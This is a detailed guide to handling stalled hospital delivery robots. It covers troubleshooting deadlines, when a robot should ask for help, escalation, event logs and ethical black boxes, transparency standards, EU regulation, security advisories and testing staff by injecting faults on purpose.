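A stopped robot can usually stay where it is, because moving it may spoil its position estimate and hide the cause of the stoppage. But someone has to move it if it blocks a bed, a fire exit or the only working lift. A robot waiting for a lift may drive off when the lift responds, so anyone about to push it or reach into its box should first press the emergency stop to keep the wheels from turning.

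Staff also need to check the load quickly. If a tube has leaked, they have to clean up the spill and repeat the test, even if the robot is soon moving again.

### Ten minutes at the lift

Whether the delivery can wait depends on its deadline. Suppose the blood sample must reach the laboratory within 30 minutes, the nurse finds the robot after 12 minutes, and carrying the sample there takes 8 minutes.

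**Time for troubleshooting = 30 − 12 − 8 = 10 minutes**

Someone therefore has to set off on foot by minute 22. The ten minutes also have to cover finding someone who is free and opening the box. If a porter needs four minutes to reach the lift and one to unlock the box, the nurse has to call him within five minutes.

A repaired robot also needs time to travel. In Utrecht, HOSBOT took about 1.7 times as long as a person to complete a delivery task. At that pace, the eight-minute walk would take a robot nearly 14 minutes, so it would have to be moving again within about four minutes of the nurse's arrival. If the repair takes seven minutes, the robot can make the next delivery, but someone still has to carry this sample by hand.

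| Minute | Latest moment for |
|---|---|
| 16 | The robot to set off again and still arrive on time |
| 17 | The nurse to call the porter |
| 22 | Someone to set off with the sample in hand |
| 30 | The sample to reach the laboratory |

If someone takes the sample out at minute 12 and carries it, it arrives at minute 20 and the repair no longer has a deadline. Troubleshooting first makes sense only if nobody is free to carry the sample or the fix takes seconds. A load of linen can usually wait. When nobody knows the deadline, staff should treat the load as urgent, since the worst result is an unnecessary walk. The danger is that staff keep trying one more fix until minute 25, and an alarm on the nurse's phone is an easy safeguard against this.

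### A pharmacy's emergency plan

*Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital pharmacy in Qingdao, China, that prepares about 3,500 bags of intravenous medication a day and sends them to the wards by robot. If a robot leaves its path, has a hardware fault or meets a lift malfunction, manual delivery starts at once, without any troubleshooting first, and property management staff have to get the bags to the ward on time. Each robot can carry medicines for four departments, so waiting to see whether it recovers could delay all four.

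To prevent failures, the robot checks itself each time it starts and gets monthly maintenance. Engineers also trained the pharmacy staff one to one, and short instructions hang on the equipment.

The pharmacy had four minor failures in the first three months, all in the machine that labels the bags. The machine misidentified the solvent (the fluid in the bag) twice, and its paper jammed twice. Staff resolved all four within ten minutes, and no medicine reached a ward late. Under the plan, staff on duty fix such problems on the spot with remote help from engineers, and switch to manual labelling only if the failure is severe.

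The delivery robots had no incidents, which is encouraging but means that the robot part of the plan was never tested in practice. Xu and colleagues also don't report the number of robot trips, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

A fallback like this needs enough staff. Seven workers delivered to 20 wards before the robots came, and seven now serve 40 wards with the robots' help. If a lift fault stopped every robot, those seven would have to supply twice as many wards on foot as before. Any hospital with such a plan should check that its night rota assigns someone to make the deliveries, because the fallback won't work without them.

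### When the robot should try again

Some faults clear before anybody arrives. If a lift does not reply because of a passing network glitch, calling it again may be enough. But each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is a lasting one. Suppose nine in ten unanswered calls come from a glitch, where each retry works 80% of the time, and one in ten comes from a dead controller, where no retry works. The first retry then has a 72% chance of working. The chance falls to 51% after one failed retry, 21% after two and 5% after three. Two or three quick retries are sensible here, but a tenth would needlessly delay the sample.

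The robot should retry only actions that are harmless to repeat. It can call a lift again, but it should not keep driving when there are signs that its position estimate is wrong.

Waiting without a time limit also causes problems. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied robots that towed carts through a Danish hospital's basement. When a robot met an obstacle it could not avoid, it waited for the obstacle to go away, which could run down its battery.

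Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate when a robot should act on its own diagnosis and when it should ask a person. They measure costs in units of one retry. The right repair costs 1, and a wrong one costs 10 more because the robot has to undo it and start again. Asking costs 3 for the interruption. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

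**Acting alone = 11 − 10p**

**Asking first = 6 − 1.5p**

Trying a repair and asking for help carry the same penalty when p is about 0.59, so a robot that is right less often than that should ask. The robot at the lift, with its 72% probability of a wrong position, should try re-estimating the position first, because the penalty is 3.8 for trying and 4.9 for asking. But if the penalty for a wrong repair doubles because the sample is urgent, the threshold rises to 76% and the same robot should ask. If the only nurse is busy and the penalty for a question is 6 instead of 3, the threshold falls to 24%.

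The formula works only if p comes from counting how often past diagnoses were right. Pathak and Krishna tested six openly available vision-language models on simulated failures of a robot arm, and the models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were correct. A fourfold change in the penalty for asking a question also had no effect on how often the models asked one.

Another sensor can also be a better source of information than a person. In the same simulation, a simple classifier using force readings identified why an object had slipped from the gripper 99% of the time, while no method using camera images got above 55%. A delivery robot should finish checking its own sensors and network before it interrupts a nurse. The nurse's answer may also be less reliable than the assumed 80%, since the kitchen staff in the Danish basement could not tell whether a technical error or a person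 had stopped the robot.

### How the robot should ask for help

A robot's request for help should name the action it needs. Tellex, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Recovering from failure by asking for help*, built a system that detects a failure and asks for something specific, such as "the white table leg that is on the black table." Most language software works out what given words refer to, but this system starts with the help it needs and searches for words that a person would interpret correctly. For example, it adds "on the black table" if there might be two white legs. Once the person has helped, the robot carries on alone. In an online evaluation and a study with users, these requests got more effective help than fixed ones.

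However, the method assumes one kind of listener, though a relative knows much less about the robot than a technician does. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested the effect of this difference in knowledge with 240 people in a browser game. Some wrote requests on a robot's behalf, and others, the listeners, tried to carry them out. In the repair task, listeners had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak". The parts were labelled with their names for the "expert" group but not for the "novices".

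| What the request contained | Experts who succeeded | Novices who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Part names and visible descriptions | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible descriptions only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The first row comes from only 19 requests, and people chose their own wording, so the descriptions may not account for the whole difference. Invented names are also the worst case, because a novice cannot guess what they mean. Still, the gap is very large, and the writers knew that their readers might not see the names.

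Requests written by three language models did not close the gap between experts and novices either. Across all four tasks in the game, experts succeeded in 73.9% of their attempts at these requests and novices in 57.5%. Players could not ask questions about a request, as a nurse can if someone answers the robot's help line.

A robot that doesn't know who is reading its request should give both the name and a description of the part, as in "Please close the charging cover, the grey flap on my left side." It should focus on explaining what the helper can't find out by looking. A visitor can find Lift 2 by reading the signs, for example, but can't tell by looking which flap is the charging cover.

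### Who makes the repair

**Ward staff** are closest to the robot, so a short list on it should show what they may try: clearing the way, pressing the lift button, pushing in a loose plug and restarting the robot once. When they have tried the list or the time is up, they should escalate rather than borrow a login or unscrew a panel.

**In-house support** can be modest. Health Facilities Management's *Robots aid Froedtert Hospital's EVS team* reports that a member of the cleaning team at the Milwaukee hospital uses a computer or tablet to monitor five linen and waste robots for problems. That person knows the building and can walk to the robot. If no one is assigned this job, whoever is nearest ends up doing it. Tornbjerg Eriksen's *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (2023), based on fieldwork at three Danish hospitals, concludes that a clear division of responsibility and dedicated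 support staff are vital.

**Remote operators** can deal with problems that need judgement but no physical intervention. In a German project described in Fraunhofer IML's *A Game-Changer for Hospital Logistics*, a stuck robot sends an error report to a control station. An operator there puts on smart glasses that show the robot's surroundings in 3D, steers it past the obstacle and hands control back. The software stores what the operator did so that the robot can learn from it. The connection runs over 5G, partly because using the hospital's Wi-Fi could break patient-data rules. A pilot at a hospital in Münster ended in November 2023, but Fraunhofer IML gives no response times or success rates.

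Commercial support works similarly. Aethon's *It's more than a delivery robot* promises a command centre that monitors customers' robots around the clock and steps in when necessary, with local technicians for customers who have a maintenance plan. Yardi's *Medical Robots* reports the company's claim that it resolves over 97% of alerts remotely, without the customer's involvement. This vendor figure doesn't show how long each alert took to resolve, and many of the alerts may be trivial. If a hospital's robots raised 50 alerts a day, a 97% rate would still leave local staff with three to handle every two days.

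Response times are hard to find. A US veterans' hospital contract listed by BidNet Direct includes them, but it covers a pharmacy dispensing system, not a mobile robot. The contractor must phone back within 30 minutes and, if a remote fix is impossible, come within 24 hours. Maintenance takes place only from 8:00 to 4:30 on weekdays, about a quarter of the week, so a fault at 5:00 on a Friday afternoon could wait 63 hours before the next working week starts.

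| Who | Suited to | Cannot deal with | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward staff | Obstacles, loose plugs, one restart | Software, network and lift faults | Labelling faults fixed within 10 minutes (Xu and colleagues) |
| Hospital engineers | Doors, lifts, network | Much of the robot's own software | None found |
| Remote operator | Lost position, a way round an obstacle | Physical repairs, or anything while the connection is down | None for robots; 30 minutes by phone for the dispensing system (BidNet Direct) |
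| Vendor's technician | Broken parts | Lifts and doors that belong to others | None for robots; 24 hours for the dispensing system (BidNet Direct) |

The nurse at the lift has 10 minutes, which is too short to wait for even a 30-minute phone response. Escalation can therefore rarely save the delivery in progress, so staff should start the fallback without waiting for the call.

A hospital may also have only one possible maintenance supplier. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2021) sought monthly full maintenance for two laboratory TUGs in Albany. For its New Orleans robots, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) named the manufacturer as the only responsible source for an 11-month maintenance contract. A buyer with only one supplier should get response times, including those for nights and weekends, into the contract before signing, while it still has some bargaining power.

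### Returning the robot to service

A robot that moves again may still have the fault. To confirm the repair, someone should make the robot repeat the step that failed. For example, a robot that failed to use a lift should call it, ride it empty and arrive on the right floor. A start-up self-check is not enough, because the robot can pass it even when the lift controller isn't working.

Intermittent faults need more than one test. If a bad link loses one lift call in five, a single test call will succeed 80% of the time with the fault still there. Ten calls in a row will all succeed about 11% of the time, and it takes 14 to get below 5%. Staff are unlikely to stand at a lift for 14 calls, so it is more practical to let the robot carry linen for a day before it carries blood again.

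In the hospital platform described by Schmidt and colleagues, a robot regularly reports its status and gets no new tasks while the status is "error". Staff should finish the test before resetting the status, or the robot may leave with the next sample before anyone knows whether it can deliver it. They should also cancel the old job. If someone has delivered the sample by hand but the software still lists it in box 1, the laboratory may look for it twice. Similarly, under the Qingdao plan, staff register the bags by hand when the data link fails, and the IT department synchronises the records afterwards.

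The person who closes the incident should then add it to the hospital's inventory of faults, noting what staff tried and how the load was transported. An entry of only "restarted, OK" is a sign that nobody looked for the cause.

### Restarts, workarounds and lost practice

A restart can clear an error without correcting the fault behind it. It may also wipe temporary data that an engineer would need, so staff should photograph the screen first. If a robot stops at the same lift five times a week and each restart takes two minutes, the hospital loses ten minutes a week, and a two-hour repair would save as much time as it took within 12 weeks. But if five nurses each lose two minutes, none of them has much reason to report the fault. A simple rule is to refer a problem to an engineer when it needs a second restart within a week, even if that restart worked.

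Workarounds hide faults in a similar way. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found that eight of the 16 kitchen staff they interviewed did jobs meant for the robots because they could not rely on the robots to do them. Each had a good reason, but together they had made the fallback permanent, which also kept those jobs out of any count of stoppages. Togeby (2024) reports in *Robots in Hospitals May Create More Work for Staff* that staff elsewhere in Denmark walked behind the robots to make sure they finished.

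Other workarounds are dangerous. Leaving a key card on the wall, as the researchers in Tartu did, is risky, and wedging a fire door open for a robot would be even riskier. The Danish porters, who gained nothing from the robots and had to squeeze past them, sometimes switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The porters needed a permitted way to move a robot aside and a number to call afterwards, because reprimands would not have given them more room in the corridor.

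The better a robot works, the less practice staff get at doing its tasks themselves. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that one robot makes about 81% of a Bavarian ward's laboratory runs, or 142 out of 176 a month. The total is a rough guess based on ten runs by one nurse. If it is right, each of the ward's four nurses has gone from 44 runs a month to eight or nine, and a new colleague might make very few. A nurse who has to make the run on her first night shift needs to know which entrance is open, where to leave an urgent sample and whom to tell.

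Monthly maintenance is a good time to practise, because the robot is out of use anyway. Staff can carry the samples that day and time the walk. If it takes 11 minutes instead of eight, the nurse at the lift has seven minutes for troubleshooting rather than ten.

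## Controls, displays and records that support oversight

The nurse at the lift can use her ten minutes only if she can stop the robot, open its box and, if necessary, push it aside. The engineer who comes later needs a record of what the robot measured and did before it stopped. Controls, displays and records like these let the responsible staff oversee the robot, which means seeing what it is doing, judging it, intervening and reviewing it afterwards. Each one requires money, staff time or floor space, or reduces privacy, so a hospital should know what trouble it prevents.

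### Stopping, moving and parking the robot

An emergency stop is a button on the robot that stops the wheels whatever the software is doing. It protects people from a robot that keeps pushing when it should have halted. Releasing the button should not make the robot drive off, so restarting has to require a second, deliberate action. The button can also stop a robot that has no fault. If a child presses it or a passing trolley knocks it, the robot stands in the corridor until somebody resets it.

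Staff also need a pause button for ordinary situations, such as letting a bed through a doorway. A paused robot keeps its job and its position on the map, and drives on when someone taps the button again. Without one, staff would use the emergency stop for everything. But people forget they have paused a robot, so the software might end each pause after two minutes with a warning sound. The robot could then drive off while someone is reaching into the box, so a pause is no substitute for the emergency stop in that situation.

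Manual push mode releases the brakes and disconnects the motors so that a person can roll the robot away. Staff can use it to move a dead robot out of the way only if it works without power. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. In the simulation, the suit stiffened and a paramedic could not move the wearer's injured arm. The investigators recommended a design that cannot freeze under load when the power fails. A delivery robot has a similar flaw if its brakes lock when the battery dies and cannot then be released. The drawbacks of push mode are that a heavy robot can roll away on a ramp and that the robot has to find its place on the map again afterwards.

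Safe parking gives the robot somewhere to go when it cannot finish a job. Engineers mark a few bays on the map, away from fire exits and bed routes, and the robot drives to the nearest one if the lift fails. The robots in Tartu needed something like this because their fleet software could not make them wait out of the way when a corridor filled up. Parking bays take up floor space, which hospitals seldom have to spare. A robot that has lost its position should not try to park, since it might stop in front of a fire exit. A robot carrying blood is easier to overlook in a bay than in front of a lift, so it should alert a nurse before it drives there to park.

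### Showing what the robot is doing

A robot waiting for a lift looks the same as one that is stuck outside it. Staff who cannot tell the difference will interrupt a working robot or walk past a stuck one. At a minimum, the robot needs different signals for waiting, needing help and having been stopped by a person.

The robot should also show its next movement, especially in tight spaces. In Tacoma, Moxi drove into a lift and wedged a nurse into the corner. The nurse might have got out in time if the robot had signalled that it was about to drive in. *Help or Hindrance* (2025), a study of a robotic crash cart in simulated emergencies, cites feedback from healthcare workers that speech, lights and alerts may all be useful. The study offers little evidence about corridors, but the signals are the same. People need time to learn what colours mean, so a short text such as "Waiting for Lift 2"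 should go with them.

A display can also be wrong. If the software that drives the robot crashes, a separate screen may keep showing "Waiting" for hours. The screen should switch to "Needs help" automatically if it receives no update for a few seconds.

A fleet dashboard shows every robot's location, job, battery charge and state on one screen, so staff can notice if a robot has stopped in a basement. The platform that Schmidt and colleagues installed in two Bavarian hospitals gathers much of this information from the robots' regular status reports, called heartbeats. A robot that has lost its connection cannot report an error, and its last heartbeat may still read "ready", so the dashboard should show how old that heartbeat is. If heartbeats come every ten seconds, the software can flag a robot that has stopped sending them after about half a minute. Somebody has to watch the dashboard,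 and raising an alarm for every brief gap in the Wi-Fi will add to alarm fatigue.

### Access rights and a responsible person

Anyone should be able to stop or pause the robot without a login. Opening a box, restarting the robot or changing its map should require a login, with rights that depend on the person's role. For example, a nurse can open boxes addressed to her ward, a porter can restart the robot once, and a hospital engineer can clear errors and edit the map. The vendor's remote operator can connect for a limited time after someone at the hospital agrees. These limits keep a visitor from taking medicines and a vendor from changing the software without telling anyone.

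Badge locks can shut out staff who need access. An agency nurse on a night shift may find an urgent sample in a box that her badge does not open. An emergency override would let any clinical badge open the box and immediately notify the ward that sent the sample. Without an override, staff will probably share a login, and the record will no longer show who took the sample.

Each robot also needs a named person who is responsible for it, because each ward tends to leave shared equipment for another to look after. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard recorder for robots in which this person's name and contact details are compulsory, while the operating organisation's name is optional. One person cannot always be on duty, so the contact number should reach whoever is on the rota at the time.

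The person responsible for the robot could become a scapegoat. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) cite research on "moral crumple zones", where human operators take the blame for accidents they could not fully control. The responsible person therefore needs the authority to take the robot out of service. In research cited in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), caregivers were willing to give robots a lot of autonomy for suitable tasks, but they also expected to be involved at various times so that they kept their responsibility for care.

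### A minimum log for the stoppage at the lift

An event log is the robot's time-stamped record of sensor readings, decisions, actions and human interventions. Without one, an engineer has only people's memories and whatever data survives the restart. The table shows a minimum log for the lift example, with invented entries. The nurse accepts the alarm at 14:06, and the sample is due at the laboratory at 14:24.

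| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the recorder's clock and on the robot's | 14:04:10 and 14:04:08 | How to match the log to the lift's own records |
| Robot, software version and map version | Robot 3, software 5.2, map 18 | Whether a recent change caused the fault |
| Job, box and deadline | Job 417, box 1, due 14:24 | How urgent the load was, without naming the patient |
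| Position, and how well the scan fits the map | Third floor, outside Lift 2; fit 94% | Whether the robot was lost |
| Doorway reading | Clear | Whether something was in the way |
| Messages to and from the lift | Calls at 14:02, 14:03 and 14:04; no reply | Whether the lift controller or its link failed |
| Network | Strong signal; fleet server replied at 14:04 | Whether the robot's own connection failed |
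| Wheel speed, requested and measured | 0 and 0 | Whether the robot was waiting, or trying to move and failing |
| Battery | 62% | Whether low power played a part |
| Decision and reason | Stop and ask for help; lift silent after three calls | Why the robot gave up |
| Alarm | Sent 14:04, accepted 14:06 | How long it took to get help |
| Human interventions | Emergency stop 14:06; box 1 opened by badge 14:07 | Who had the sample, and from when |
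| Repair and test | Lift controller restarted 15:20; empty test ride passed 15:32 | Whether anyone confirmed the repair |
| Gaps in the record | None | Whether a missing entry means that nothing happened |

If the lift's own records do not show the 14:02 call, the call never reached the lift. If they show the call and a reply, the reply got lost on the way back. Comparing the two records works only if the clocks agree. The calls are a minute apart, so if the lift's clock is a minute out, the engineer may match each call to the wrong entry.

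The log takes little storage. If the robot writes 500 bytes every second, it produces about 43 megabytes a day and 1.3 gigabytes in 30 days. A minimum log should leave out video and sound, which would take far more storage and would also record patients and visitors who have nothing to do with the stoppage.

Even without video, the log contains data about staff. According to Winfield and colleagues, safety teams in aviation and similar industries usually keep the data they collect out of disciplinary procedures, so that people will report problems honestly. A hospital should do the same with the log, because nurses will avoid using their badges if the records can be used to discipline them.

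### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study robot ethics, argued in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it is irresponsible to deploy social robots (those that interact with people) without one.

The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues specifies three kinds of record for a robot's data recorder. The first identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the responsible person. The second lists how many entries the recorder holds and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third, which makes up most of the data, covers the robot's operation, including motor commands, sensor values, battery level, Wi-Fi strength, and decisions with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. When the memory is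 full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

A hospital robot's recorder could overwrite the data on a fault before anyone investigates. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may keep only 30 seconds. If a robot stopped on a Friday evening and nobody investigated until Monday, even 25 hours of data would not go back far enough. A hospital should keep at least several weeks of data and have the software lock the entries around each stoppage.

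The draft would also need additions before its records could be used to explain the stoppage at the lift. Apart from housekeeping entries such as the robot's clock time and a checksum, every field in the operating records is optional, including the reason for a decision. The draft has no field for the robot's position on its map or for messages to a lift. Manufacturers can define up to 99 fields of their own, but if each defines them differently, much of the benefit of a standard is lost. One of the draft's sample records illustrates the clock problem, as it is dated 20 April 2022 but gives 1 May as the date of its newest entry.

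The researchers then tested the recorder in staged accidents. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot in April 2022. A volunteer played an older man lying injured on his kitchen floor while Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot that should have called for help, wandered around. Others played the neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and house manager. Two investigators who did not know the script inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the recorder's data. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. The project's website, RoboTIPS (2025), reports the same result for the full version of the test in July 2022.

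*Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield and colleagues, describes a fictional investigation of the same story. It is useful for hospitals because the robot reported a fault to the wrong person. The robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's network hub and had asked the resident, Rose, aloud for help, but she probably did not understand the problem. Disinfectant wipes had almost certainly damaged its sensors as well. The investigators use why-because analysis, testing each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. They recommend that the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer over a backup link instead of telling the user.

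In the exoskeleton accident staged in February 2024, the recorder stored 12 values once a second. All of them dropped to zero when the wearer fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were less sure whether the wearer had pushed a colleague during an earlier scuffle. The recorder showed no arm movement, but a minor fault had kept it from storing the muscle-sensor data that could have settled the question.

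These trials show that investigators can use such a recorder, but not how much it helps, because no second team investigated without it. Volunteers carried out the investigations in a single day, and the researchers who proposed the recorder also staged the accidents. On another robot, zeros in the record might also mean that the link to the recorder had failed while the robot kept running. A recorder with its own small battery could record a lost link separately.

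### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

A hospital can use the standard IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, 2021), to specify how much a robot must disclose, and to whom. Its scope includes care robots, and it sets levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) summarises the draft standard's levels for two of these groups as they apply to robots.

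| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
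| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but a manufacturer can provide one level for users without the others. The first level for the public requires that people can recognise the robot as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data the robot collects.

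The standard has no separate group for technicians. They use the manual like other users, but to find a fault they need the kind of log that the standard reserves for investigators. A hospital should therefore ask for the investigators' levels and give its engineers access to the log every day, not just after an accident.

For a fictional hospital cleaning robot, Winfield and colleagues specify levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators, because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. These levels seem too low for a delivery robot that uses lifts. Its behaviour is simple, but it can halt for complicated reasons, which both the nurse and the engineer need to know. Level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators would be a better minimum.

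A claim that a robot "complies with IEEE 7001" means little, because under the draft a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a manual could be enough for that. Buyers should ask for the level reached for each group and the evidence for it. Higher levels also carry risks, since a detailed explanation can reveal private information, help an attacker or make users too confident in the machine.

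### How well staff catch bad advice

Controls and displays help only if people use them well. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, tested how well nurses and doctors could tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice. The 24 participants played the resource nurse, who assigns each patient a nurse and a room, in a simulated labour ward. Each participant did four ten-minute runs, two with advice from a small humanoid robot and two with advice from a computer with the same voice. The robot and the computer each gave good advice in one run and bad advice in the other, and the participants did not know which to expect.

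The software had learned to give good advice from more than 3,000 decisions by seven experienced nurses. To give bad advice, it recommended the options it ranked lowest. Some of these were impossible, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room.

| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 26 of 204 (13%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

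The differences between the robot and the computer were not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the robot's physical presence made people accept more bad advice. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), which describes the learning method, reports almost the same rates for labour nurses, who accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones. The two papers probably share some participants, so this is not independent confirmation.

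A human check that stops seven out of eight bad recommendations is valuable, but too weak to be the only safeguard. Suppose a robot makes 200 recommendations a day and four of them are bad. If staff rejected good and bad recommendations at the same rates as people did with the robot in the experiment, they would stop three or four bad ones a day and let one through every two days. They would also reject about 19 good ones a day.

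In practice, staff might catch fewer bad recommendations. Half the advice in the experiment was bad, which gave people a reason to stay alert, and much of the bad advice must have been obvious to an expert. Some evidence also suggests that a period of good advice makes people less careful. When the computer's advice had been bad from the start, people accepted 6.7% of it in the second run. When it turned bad in the third run, after two good ones, they accepted 17.6%. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.036 for this difference. A two-sided test, which the paper uses for its main comparisons, gives 0.073, so the effect is less certain than the reported value suggests. Acceptance of the robot's bad advice rose by less, and the rise was not statistically significant.

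The participants could see the whole ward on their screens, but a nurse at the lift cannot see whether the lift controller is not responding or the robot's position estimate is wrong, so asking the nurse to approve the robot's diagnosis adds very little protection. Human approval works best where the display gives people the evidence they need. Where it does not, the hospital needs fixed limits in the software, such as a rule that the robot never drives when its scan does not match the map.

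### Which rules apply

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. Winfield and colleagues note that the 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not toys or medical robots. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, still listed that edition in September 2026. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more widely, so a purchase contract should specify the edition. *ARC* also points out that such standards cover physical matters like collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority.

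A robot that carries linen is not obviously a personal care robot. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers many similar vehicles but excludes areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, such as a hospital corridor at visiting time. Hospitals should ask the manufacturer which standard it used and how it dealt with the parts that do not fit the robot or its setting.

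In the European Union, a delivery robot counts as machinery under the Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine, stop and start it, and move it to a safe position. The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, which must remain available for five years after each upload. This log is meant to prove to the authorities that the machine complies, so a hospital that wants to use a log for troubleshooting has to put this in its contract.

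Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it safely, and they must remain aware that they may rely on it too much. For machinery, an AI system is broadly high-risk if it performs a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess it. A robot that relies on a trained neural network to decide when to stop for people could therefore be covered, but one that uses a conventional safety scanner for this probably would not be.

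The Act, as adopted in 2024, set its requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The amendments may also change how the Act treats machinery, so buyers should check the current consolidated text. Even where Article 14 does not apply, it is sensible to include its list in a tender.

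Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) covers products intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. A robot that carries a blood sample does none of these things, so it may fall outside both laws even though a doctor depends on the test result. Schmidt and colleagues state that their robot platform is not a medical device, although they designed it to comply with the EU regulation so that medical products could connect to it later.

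A robot's function can change whether it is a medical device. A robot that measures a patient's oxygen level for clinical use is probably a medical device, but a patrol robot that detects falls is harder to classify. If a hospital adds a sensor to a delivery robot, it should check the robot's legal status again.

A robot that falls outside these laws is cheaper to bring to market, but nobody has to report its malfunctions to a medical device regulator. Winfield and colleagues mention that researchers studying surgical robots could draw on 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collected between 2000 and 2013. No comparable collection exists for delivery robots, which helps explain why their stoppage rates are hard to find.

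### Security

Oversight fails if unauthorized people can use the controls. In April 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five vulnerabilities in the server software for Aethon's TUG delivery robots, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory. An attacker could exploit some of them without a valid login. Anyone who could reach the server might have taken control of robots, interfered with deliveries or seen confidential information. Aethon released an update to fix the flaws, but similar ones could occur in any system that controls a fleet from one place.

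Keeping that system off the internet reduces the danger. The Bavarian platform runs on a local server and needs only the hospital's own network. However, a vendor's remote operator then cannot connect to a stuck robot unless the hospital opens a temporary connection. Schmidt and colleagues do not cover security in detail, and local hosting alone would not stop an attacker already on the network.

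Someone at the hospital also has to be responsible for updates, which means receiving security notices, installing the fix and repeating the lift test before the robot carries samples again. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since September 2026 to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's cybersecurity requirements for connected medical devices do not cover a delivery robot that is not a medical device, so the hospital has to set its own security terms.

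The log can help reveal an attack. In a mock investigation that RoboTIPS ran in June 2023, investigators used witness statements and recorder data to find out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved in a scenario involving a software virus. But an intruder may also alter the log. The checksum in the draft recorder standard can reveal accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so someone who changes an entry can calculate a new checksum to match. Digital signatures, and a copy on a server that the robot's accounts cannot edit, would make tampering much harder to hide. The emergency stop should cut power to the wheels through its own wiring, so that a nurse can still stop the robot when an intruder controls its software.

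## Testing whether staff can diagnose and correct faults

Clear messages, a pause button and a good log help only if the staff on duty can use them. A hospital can check this by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching how the robot and the people around it respond. Because the testers know the true cause, they can tell whether staff found it, which is often impossible after a real stoppage.

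### Choosing the faults

The faults should come from the hospital's own inventory or, before it buys a robot, from the experience of other hospitals. The test should include both common faults and rare ones that could hurt somebody, with a mix of external and internal causes. The table shows a possible set for a robot carrying an urgent sample.

| Injected fault | How to cause it | What a nurse should do |
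|---|---|---|
| Blocked lift doorway (external) | Park an empty bed in front of the lift | Move the bed |
| Silent lift controller (internal) | Block the robot's messages to the lift | Carry the sample by hand and report the lift |
| Wrong position estimate (internal) | Shift the estimate by two metres with the motors off | Carry the sample and call support |
| Lost connection (internal) | Switch off the robot's wireless link | Carry the sample and call IT |
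| Parked bed and silent controller | Park the bed and block the messages | Move the bed, notice that the robot is still stuck, and carry the sample |
| No fault | Hold the lift on another floor for a minute | Leave the robot alone |

The trial without a fault identifies staff who intervene whenever a robot is waiting, even if nothing is wrong. They might do well in the other trials but would waste time every day. At least one trial should also give a wrong explanation, since diagnosis software makes mistakes. If the screen reports a lift controller fault while a bed is blocking the doorway, nurses should trust what they see over the screen.

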